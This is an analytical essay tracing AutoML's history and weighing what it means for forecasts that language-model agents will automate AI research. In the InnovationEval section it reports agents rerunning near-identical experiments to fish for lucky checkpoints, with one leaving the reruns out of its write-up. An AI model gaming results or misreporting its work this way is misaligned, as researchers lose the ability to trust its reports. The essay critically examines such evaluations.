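Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of algorithms, $\Lambda^{(j)}$ contains the possible settings of algorithm $A^{(j)}$, and $L$ is the error on one of $k$ cross-validation splits. The paper's main step was to treat the choice of algorithm as one more hyperparameter, at the top of a tree. An algorithm's settings become active only when the search selects that algorithm. Bayesian optimization can then search over algorithms and settings together, provided that its surrogate model can handle inactive settings, as the models in SMAC and TPE can.

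SMAC also saves time when computing the sum in the formula. It tests a new configuration on one split first and drops it if it does worse there than the best configuration so far. It tests a configuration on every split only if that configuration continues to do at least as well as the best one. SMAC picks every second configuration at random, in case the surrogate model is misleading.

The search space had 768 hyperparameters and included methods for selecting input columns and combining classifiers. Hutter summarizes the results on 21 datasets, with each run using four processor cores for 30 hours. Auto-WEKA beat the best single classifier with default settings, even when that classifier was chosen by its test score, which no real user could do. The relative improvement was more than 10% on six datasets. In cross-validation, Auto-WEKA did better than random search on 20 of the 21 datasets,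 but the search itself minimized cross-validation error, so this comparison is weaker evidence of performance on new data.

### Auto-sklearn

Auto-sklearn, which Hutter's group in Freiburg published in 2015, applied the same idea to scikit-learn, the standard machine learning library for Python. It had 110 hyperparameters and added one step before the Bayesian optimization and one after it. The developers explain both steps in *Contest Winner* (KDnuggets, 2016).

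Auto-sklearn warm-starts its search. It comes with the results of earlier searches on 140 datasets. For a new dataset, it finds the most similar of these and first tries the settings that worked best on them. StatLog and METAL took the same approach, but in Auto-sklearn a poor match wastes only a few trials because the search continues afterwards.

Bayesian optimization trains many models and normally discards all but the best. Auto-sklearn keeps them and, after the search, builds an ensemble from them using a method called ensemble selection. The method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds whichever model most improves the average prediction on validation data. It can add the same model more than once.

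Suppose the right answer is 10, and models A and B predict 12 and 7. The method adds A first, because its error of 2 is smaller. Adding B brings the average to 9.5, an error of 0.5. Adding A again brings it to 10.33, an error of 0.33. Adding either model as a fourth member would increase the error, so the ensemble gives A two thirds of the weight and B one third. In practice, the method averages the error over many validation examples, so it cannot fit a single answer like this.

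According to Hutter, auto-sklearn was about 100 times faster than its predecessor and needed one hour on one processor.

### Why AutoGluon did well without a search

Later tools differed mainly in how much they searched and how much they combined. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, describe several of them:

| Tool | How it chooses models | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-sklearn | Bayesian optimization with a warm start | A weighted average of models from the search |
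| TPOT | Genetic programming on whole pipelines | One evolved pipeline |
| H2O AutoML | Preset configurations, then random search | Usually a stacked ensemble |
| AutoGluon | Preset configurations only | A stacked ensemble with several layers |

A pipeline is a chain of steps that prepares data and then fits a model. TPOT represents pipelines as trees and evolves them as Koza evolved programs. It scores them on complexity as well as accuracy, which limits the trees' growth and reduces overfitting. H2O AutoML divides its time among algorithms according to a plan its developers set in advance, giving more time to those that usually do well.

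AutoGluon, which Amazon released in 2020, by default trains a fixed list of models, such as gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, with settings chosen by its developers. It doesn't search over pipelines or tune hyperparameters. It uses stacking, in which a second layer of models receives the original data together with the first layer's predictions. The second layer can then learn, for example, that one model is unreliable for customers with little history. The last layer combines the second-layer models by ensemble selection. If time remains, AutoGluon trains the same models again on different splits of the data.

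A simple calculation shows why combining can be worth more than tuning. If $m$ models have errors that average zero, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two, the expected squared error of their average prediction is

$$\sigma^2 \left( \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m} \right).$$

With five models and a correlation of 0.5, this is $0.6\,\sigma^2$, 40% less than for one model. Tuning seldom improves a method with good defaults by that much. On 15 of the 21 datasets in the Auto-WEKA experiments, the full search improved on the best untuned classifier by 10% or less, although that comparison deliberately put the search at a disadvantage.

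Stacking also avoids some of the overfitting that comes from comparing hundreds of configurations on the same validation data. It makes predictions slower, because each one requires running many models. AutoGluon offers faster settings that are somewhat less accurate.

AutoGluon's developers built their experience of many earlier datasets into its presets, so people had done part of the search for good settings before any user started the program. Auto-sklearn moved in the same direction with its second version, which replaced the warm start for each dataset with one fixed list of good pipelines and dropped most of the data preparation from the search space. TabPFN later went further by learning the whole prediction procedure in advance.

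### Competitions

The first ChaLearn AutoML Challenge, which ran from 2015 to 2016, had one track where software had to work without help on data its developers had never seen, and another where teams could adjust their methods by hand. Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues (2026), in *Thank You, and Farewell*, report that the Freiburg team, using auto-sklearn, finished in the top three in nine of the ten phases and won six. The team won both tracks in each of the final two rounds, and up to 130 teams had entered the manual track. In the second challenge, from 2017 to 2018, a new version of auto-sklearn beat 41 other systems.

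These are strong results, but the team running auto-sklearn included some of the world's leading experts on it. Gijsbers and colleagues note that the team customized it for both challenges and that not all of the changes reached the public version. In the manual track, experts with a good tool beat other experts, which supports the claim that AutoML makes experts more productive. The second challenge compared only automatic systems, and most entries failed to return a result on some datasets, often because they ran out of memory.

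Google tested its AutoML software for tabular data at KaggleDays in San Francisco in April 2019. Teams had eight and a half hours to predict defects in car parts, and Google's entry came second out of 74, ahead of some of the highest-ranked competitors on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. This is the strongest single piece of evidence that software can match experts at modelling, but it covers only one dataset, and people had much less time to study the data than in a normal competition, which lasts months.

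AutoGluon's developers tried longer competitions and reported in 2020 that, after four hours of training on the raw data, it beat 99% of the participants in two popular Kaggle contests. Gijsbers and colleagues caution that Kaggle rankings are hard to interpret because many entries are test runs that do not even beat a simple baseline, and most of the results are years old, so new software is compared with people who had older methods and hardware. They also cite a 2021 comparison in which the best people still found better solutions than any of the AutoML tools tested.

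Gijsbers and colleagues compared nine AutoML tools more fairly by running them on 71 classification and 33 regression tasks, with the tools' developers helping to set them up. Earlier comparisons had made basic mistakes, such as giving one tool six hours and another one hour, or averaging a tool's results only over the datasets on which it had not crashed. AutoGluon's most accurate setting had the best average rank overall. The benchmark leaves out free text and data that change over time, which most of the tools could not handle well.

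In all these tests, somebody else had already defined the problem, gathered the data into one table and chosen the score, so the tests measure only the part of the work that AutoML was designed for.

### Who used the tools

Gijsbers and colleagues cite a survey of 307 practitioners in which 69% at least partly automated model selection and tuning. In *Position*, Lindauer, Karl and colleagues (2024) put total downloads of AutoML packages at over 100,000 a month. Downloads overstate the number of users because company servers often reinstall the same package, but this is still wide use for specialist software.

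Pichai had hoped that within three to five years AutoML would enable hundreds of thousands of developers to design new neural networks. The popular AutoML packages mostly choose and combine standard models for tabular data, and few of their users design new networks. By 2022, the end of Pichai's timeframe, hundreds of thousands of developers may well have been using neural networks, but mostly by adapting pretrained ones, so they did not need to design their own.

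Google kept automated training as a product, but in 2021 it moved its AutoML services into a larger platform, Vertex AI, where experts can also write their own training code. In September 2024 it stopped offering new AutoML training for text classification and related tasks. It directed those customers to its Gemini language models, which are general pretrained models rather than the custom ones Cloud AutoML was meant to build.

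### The researchers' own assessment

In a 2024 paper, Lindauer and eight co-authors, a group that includes several of the people who built auto-sklearn, say that AutoML has at least partly achieved two of its goals, finding accurate models efficiently and supporting research. They conclude that the field has not reached its potential on the third, opening machine learning to people without training in it.

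They give several reasons. The systems mostly optimize accuracy, while users may also need a model they can explain to a regulator or that treats groups fairly. Many tools cannot work with data spread over several tables or with measurements over time, both of which are common in practice. The tools also require the user to state the whole problem in advance, press a button and accept the result. In real projects, people often discover what they want only after seeing a first model that gets it wrong.

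Studies of users suggest that people with more technical skill wanted less automation. In one study, participants went back to building models by hand when the stakes were high, because they could not see how the tool had made its choice. In another, people with little knowledge of machine learning overestimated how well they understood the model the tool gave them. This is a problem for the plan to replace experts, because such users are the least likely to notice when a model scores suspiciously well because the answer has leaked into its inputs.

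Lindauer and colleagues agree with the 2018 critics that modelling often takes less time than other stages, such as preparing the data, and they write that it often contributes less too. They propose building tools that work with experts, which they expect to achieve more than fully automatic systems.

Gartner's forecast is harder to judge because there is no agreed way to count data science tasks. The data science jobs in the headlines did not disappear, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 113,000 data scientists in 2021 and about 203,000 in 2023. Some of that growth may come from changes in job titles, and demand might have grown faster without AutoML. Cheaper modelling can also raise demand for experts if it makes more projects worth starting.

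Dean's equation did worst in the form he proposed, which used a new search for every customer. For tables, the successful tools replaced expertise with information from earlier datasets, and needed less computation for each new problem than a search did. Auto-sklearn's warm start, AutoGluon's presets and TabPFN all work this way. The equation looks better if the computation goes into pretraining. Training a large language model takes far more computation than any architecture search described here, and many people with no expertise can then solve a new text problem by writing a prompt, though somebody still has to check that the answers are good enough.

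The Freiburg group and its offshoots closed their website, automl.org, on August 6, 2026. In their farewell, Hutter and colleagues say that the field has outgrown the site and now has its own conference, textbooks and industrial products. They describe the original aim as automating the "tedious, expert-dependent parts of machine learning". They say their tools and competition entries succeeded, but they do not claim that experts have become unnecessary. The latest product in their account is TabPFN, which users have downloaded millions of times. SAP, the German business software company, bought TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, in 2026.

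## What the AutoML record says about language-model agents doing AI research

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, described how a language-model agent had spent two days improving the training code of a small language model. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some critics replied that he had done little more than rediscover AutoML. If the critics are right, AutoML's history is a guide to what such agents will achieve, and forecasts that they will soon automate AI research look too optimistic.

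### The argument from precedent

Spelled out, the sceptical argument goes like this:

1. Earlier automation mostly tuned choices within search spaces that people had drawn.
2. Those spaces left out the best ideas, results from small test runs often failed to carry over to large ones, and full-size evaluation cost too much to do often.
3. Language-model agents share these limits.
4. Forecasts that agents will automate AI research should therefore be discounted, as the claims of 2017 should have been.

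The history mostly supports the first two premises. Learning rates tuned on narrow networks carry over to wide ones under muP, and short training runs ranked Nemotron-Flash's candidates well. AutoML-Zero fits the argument less well. Its search space was almost unrestricted, but evolution found only small, simple models. Nearly every random edit made a program worse, so the wide space was of little use without a good way of proposing changes.

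Language models may supply that. According to Kahn, Karpathy told the critics that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison" with "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments". Karpathy added that the agent had internet access.

This reply has several points in its favor. An agent that edits code can change the optimizer, the data handling and the architecture together, so it could in principle find something like Muon, an optimizer that no architecture search could find. It has also learned from much of the research literature. Most of the speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun came from ideas that people took or adapted from papers, and an agent could do the same. When a run crashes, an agent can read the error message, while a classical optimizer receives only a bad score. Agents also improve whenever a better language model comes out, while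 regularized evolution works the same way as it did in 2018.

Karpathy's plan for large models still depends on proxy evaluation. He wants swarms of agents to tune small models and promote the best ideas to larger and larger ones. He conceded that this would be far more complex than his own experiment, whose code fitted into 630 lines, but called it "just engineering".

### Autoresearch

In Karpathy's autoresearch system, the agent edits one file of training code, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The agent then uses the results so far to decide what to try next.

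In two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, a success rate of about 3%. Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, and it trained 11% faster. The improvements therefore still helped at at least one larger size, which was not true of many architectures found by automated search. But the larger model was still fairly small, and the experiment had no control. A random search over the same settings might also have found improvements in 700 tries.

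Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% performance gain on an internal model after 37 experiments overnight. This result has the same weakness, and a model that nobody has tuned much is easier to improve.

### Agents against classical optimizers

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* supplied the missing control in the same month. Ferreira's team extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's code, including the network's depth and several learning rates, and set a range for each. Some methods could change only these 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training file. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, and the team repeated every run with three random seeds.

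| Method | What it could change | Bits per byte (standard deviation) | Runs that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | – | 0.991 | – |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 (0.0002) | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 (0.0021) | 56% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | All the training code | 0.9814 (0.0046) | 12% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 (0.0036) | 16% |
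| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | All the training code | 0.9770 (0.0027) | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 (0.0019) | 11% |
| Centaur, a hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 (0.0012) | 17% |

TPE's lead over the best code-editing agent is 0.0002. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2 + 0.0027^2}{3}} \approx 0.0019,$$

so the two methods tied. The paper's conclusion that even the best agent still falls short of TPE is too strong.

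The two Qwen rows support Karpathy's point about arbitrary code. When the agent could change only 14 settings, all numbers or labels, it stayed close to its starting point and did worse than random search. It improved much more with the same language model when it could edit the code. But TPE did as well by adjusting 14 settings as Opus did by rewriting the whole file. Karpathy's code was already good, so much of the remaining gain in five-minute runs seems to have come from ordinary tuning.

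Centaur combines the two approaches. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, and on 30% of trials a language model receives the proposal, the optimizer's internal state and recent results, and can override the proposal. In one case CMA-ES proposed full attention in every layer and a batch size of 61. The language model changed these to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and a batch size of 64, which suits the hardware better. The revised configuration achieved a new best score for that run.

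Centaur's lead over TPE is about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but could still be luck with so few runs. Centaur also did worse when the language model had more control. With Qwen3.5-27B making 80% of the choices, the score was 0.9902, almost back to that of the starting settings. A model with 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.9744 when it made only 10% of the choices. That is close to the result with Opus, although it comes from two runs at the best of several ratios tested.

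These results cover one task, and the agents, unlike Karpathy's, had no internet access or other tools. Developers have also released stronger models since Opus 4.6. The comparison therefore shows that agents in early 2026 had no clear advantage at tuning a small training script, where classical methods are at their best.

### Choosing from a menu

Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, studied a longer campaign in which agents based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro directed 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. For each experiment, the agents chose one of six pretrained networks (backbones) to turn video frames into features, one of five types of network to process the sequence of features, and one of four ways to pool the results, which gives 120 possible architectures. Loss functions and training settings brought the total to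 108,000 combinations, not counting settings that vary continuously.

The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variance in scores and hyperparameters only 6%, which Li takes as evidence of genuine architecture discovery. But the 94% mostly reflects how much the backbones differed. V-JEPA 2, which was pretrained on video, did far better than the networks pretrained on still images, and all of the 100 best experiments used it. People had built and trained V-JEPA 2 and included it in the search space, where a random draw would pick it one time in six. The agents found a good combination of existing parts, much as an architecture search does.

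After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision (a score where 1 is perfect) was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. This comparison favours the agents because Li started counting their experiments after the last of four bug fixes, when they could already draw on thousands of earlier results, while random search started with none. The scores are also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 0.9245 as the best result of the whole campaign.

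The best score jumped after each bug fix, and Li concludes that the fixes produced most of the improvement over the full campaign. Fixing code is a normal part of research that AutoML never covered, and language models have an obvious advantage over classical optimizers at it. When experiments crashed, Li's system used a language model to repair the code, and 52 of 64 repairs worked the first time.

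### When an agent draws the search space

Jeong and colleagues had a language model, rather than people, design the search space. In their system, AgentNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposes up to 160 networks and training recipes and receives a score for each. The model then divides the best network into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. That allows up to $8^{20}$ (about $10^{18}$) networks, roughly as many as in the DARTS space. Finally, regularized evolution tries up to 160 combinations of these alternatives.

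Jeong's team compared the language model's own designs on six tasks with the results of searches that started from a standard human-designed network. The language model's designs did better on five, even though one of the searches had tested 500 networks. However, they stopped improving fairly early, and ordinary search could then improve them further on some tasks. The table gives test errors averaged over ten seeds.

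| Task | Language model's design | After evolution | p-value for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images projected onto a sphere | 47.4% | 45.2% | 0.014 |
| Tiled CIFAR-10 images | 10.3% | 9.1% | 0.042 |
| Chess results | 36.6% | 34.6% | 0.005 |
| Hand gestures from muscle signals | 8.1% | 8.2% | 0.633 |
| Identifying languages | 1.6% | 2.1% | 0.862 |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.0057 | 0.0066 | 0.839 |

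Evolution had extra evaluations here, so the extra testing alone might explain some of the gain. In a separate experiment with equal budgets, switching to evolution once the language model stopped improving worked better in several cases than asking the model for more designs. Random search did about as well as evolution, with each ahead on three of the six tasks.

The search space mattered much more. Jeong and colleagues compared 160 random networks from the language model's spaces with 1,000 from einspace, a search space with a hand-written grammar. On the tiled images, the error was 11.3% for the language model's networks and 69.1% for einspace's. The comparison somewhat favors the language model, because it had tested up to 160 designs before defining its space. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that people no longer have to define the search space for small tasks like these.

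The space still limits what the search can find. For the fluid-flow task, Claude Sonnet's space contained only variations on one kind of layer, and evolution could not improve on the original design. Claude Opus's space included a real alternative, which evolution selected. All three language models Jeong's team tried on this task started from the Fourier neural operator, a design people had already invented for such equations. Weaker models sometimes wrote alternatives that did not work.

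### Inventing a method

All these agents improved something that already existed and had a clear score. Full automation of AI research would also require new methods.

Epoch AI, a research organization, used InnovationEval to test whether language-model agents can invent a technique for improving a trained language model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to beat a strong older baseline. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. People had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

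Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to SDPO, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training slower. It achieved 15% when training time was equal and score increases that fell outside the rules were excluded. Even this gain seems to have come from methods that Sol had access to.

Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The best of ten runs of the same method scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless change can look like progress. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Architecture search papers once had a similar problem with lucky seeds, and as with those papers, somebody has to check the agents' results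 before using them.

The agents also had difficulty carrying out a known idea. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they did not match its results. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, while Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments.

InnovationEval's main weakness is that it covers only one human method, SDPO, which is a published success that many human projects with the same budget would fail to match. A fairer comparison would give people the same task. But Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a broader test from November 2026, reported a similar result. Five models with 12 hours and access to H100 GPUs fell below the target on its 25 machine learning research challenges.

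Google's results look far better. In *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents started with 107 papers accepted at leading machine learning conferences, along with their code, and tried to improve on each paper's method. It succeeded on 86. Each paper took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average. The agents list a method's weaknesses, propose ideas, and test them on part of the benchmark. They then test the ideas that do well on the full benchmark and revise or drop the rest.

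The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains raised the average. Relative gains also depend on the measure. Raising accuracy from 96.0% to 96.3% is a relative gain of 0.3%, but it reduces the error by 7.5%. The system also used results on the full benchmark to pick its best idea and then reported those same results, which tends to overstate the gain. An audit of 49 of the projects reproduced every score, but rerunning the same benchmark cannot detect this kind of overfitting.

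ScientistTwo changed the structure of a method that forecasts time series by looking up similar past curves. It added a step that splits each curve into slow and fast components, and a small network that sets how much weight each component gets. These additions reduced the average squared error by 2.5% compared with the original method. AutoSOTA, an earlier system, mostly changed settings. On five papers that Nam and colleagues examined closely, all of AutoSOTA's improvements were edits of a few lines at most.

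Nine human reviewers compared 33 of the papers ScientistTwo wrote with the human papers it had started from, and rated the two groups equal overall. They slightly preferred the human papers' methods and the AI papers' experiments. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that the system's papers do not yet consistently match the best conference papers, and they describe its exploration so far as local refinement.

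The two studies conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. Suppose a baseline scores 60 and a new human method scores 80. An agent that gets 15% of that gain reaches 63. InnovationEval would count this as a clear failure, but ScientistTwo would count it as a success because it is a 5% improvement on the baseline. ScientistTwo also had the latest paper's code to build on, while InnovationEval's agents had to get from an older method to a newer one. The studies suggest that agents can often improve a published method a little but seldom make larger advances by themselves.

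Improvements of this kind should add up if agents produce enough of them, but public data had not shown this by August 2026. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematical discoveries somewhat, but that discoveries of optimizations had not sped up dramatically. METR counted only public discoveries, and AI companies may be keeping their best ones secret.

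### The forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one of the boldest forecasts in May 2026. Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance at over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement. Much of the evidence comes from fast progress on benchmarks:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing papers from their code (CORE-Bench) | 21.5%, September 2024 | 95.5%, December 2025 |
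| Kaggle competitions (MLE-Bench) | 16.9%, October 2024 | 64.4%, February 2026 |
| Speeding up a small model's training code | 2.9 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |

On the last task, a person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Agents did worse on a harder test, in which they fine-tuned small language models. The best agents' models scored 25% to 28%, while versions that people had fine-tuned scored 51%.

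All these tasks have scores that a computer can check, and AutoML was also strongest on such tasks. Clark doubts that agents can come up with radical ideas yet, but his forecast does not depend on it. He argues that AI mostly advances when people scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, or run variations on earlier experiments. He calls architecture search an early version of automating those variations. He thinks AI could advance itself this way even without much creativity, though more slowly.

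The AutoML record partly supports Clark. Better training recipes, which combine many small changes, improved image networks more than most architecture searches did. But the transformer was a much larger step, and it was designed by people. Clark counts it and mixture-of-experts models among the rarer ideas that change a field.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts where Clark's forecast ends. It asks whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research, even with no additional chips. In its simplest form, the argument depends on the ratio

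$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}.$$

If efficiency doubles every six months while research effort doubles every year, $r$ is 2. Once AI systems do the research, better software also means more research effort. Progress then speeds up if $r$ is above 1. If $r$ is below 1, new ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows, and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months and conclude that $r$ is probably above 1.

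They discuss two main obstacles: a fixed supply of computing power limits the number of experiments, and training a new model can take months. They reply that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient and could keep doing so. AutoML's history gives a reason for caution. Weight sharing cut the computation for a search by a factor of thousands, but it often ranked candidates poorly. An experiment that uses less computation helps only if its result also holds for the full-size model. Developers have achieved this for learning rates but much less reliably for architectures.

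Unlike the 2017 forecasts, which overestimated AI progress, some later forecasts underestimated it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, domain experts put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) put it at 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The question was about mathematics, not the automation of research, but the result is a reason not to discount every ambitious forecast just because earlier ones failed.

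### How much the precedent should count

Language-model agents share AutoML's limits only partly. They can write code outside any fixed search space, and AgentNAS shows that a language model can design a good search space for small tasks. But the public evidence suggests that most of what agents have found combines or adjusts ideas that people had already published.

Small experiments are still an imperfect guide to large models, whoever designs them. Autoresearch's 20 changes carried over to a somewhat larger model, which is encouraging but weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The compute needed to evaluate ideas is the limit that has changed least. An agent can avoid some pointless experiments and make code run faster, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini's training, but it still has to train a large model to find out whether an idea works at that size.

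AutoML is therefore weak evidence about how capable agents will become. It is one research field, its failures had related causes, and its search methods did not improve with each new language model. Suppose a forecast gives agents a 60% chance of succeeding, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If AutoML's shortfall is 1.5 times as likely in a world where agents will also fall short as in one where they will succeed, the odds drop to 1 to 1, or a probability of 50%. If it is three times as likely, the probability drops to 33%. The lower ratio seems more reasonable, given how much agents differ from older searches. Even that correction may be too large for Clark's forecast, because he knew about architecture search when he made it.

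The precedent deserves much more weight in judging particular results. When a developer reports that an agent improved a model, AutoML's history is a reason to check how random search or TPE would have done with the same computation, how much the result varies between seeds, and whether the gain survives at full size. Ferreira's team showed how much such a control can matter when an algorithm from 2011, tuning 14 well-chosen settings, matched an agent that could rewrite all the code.
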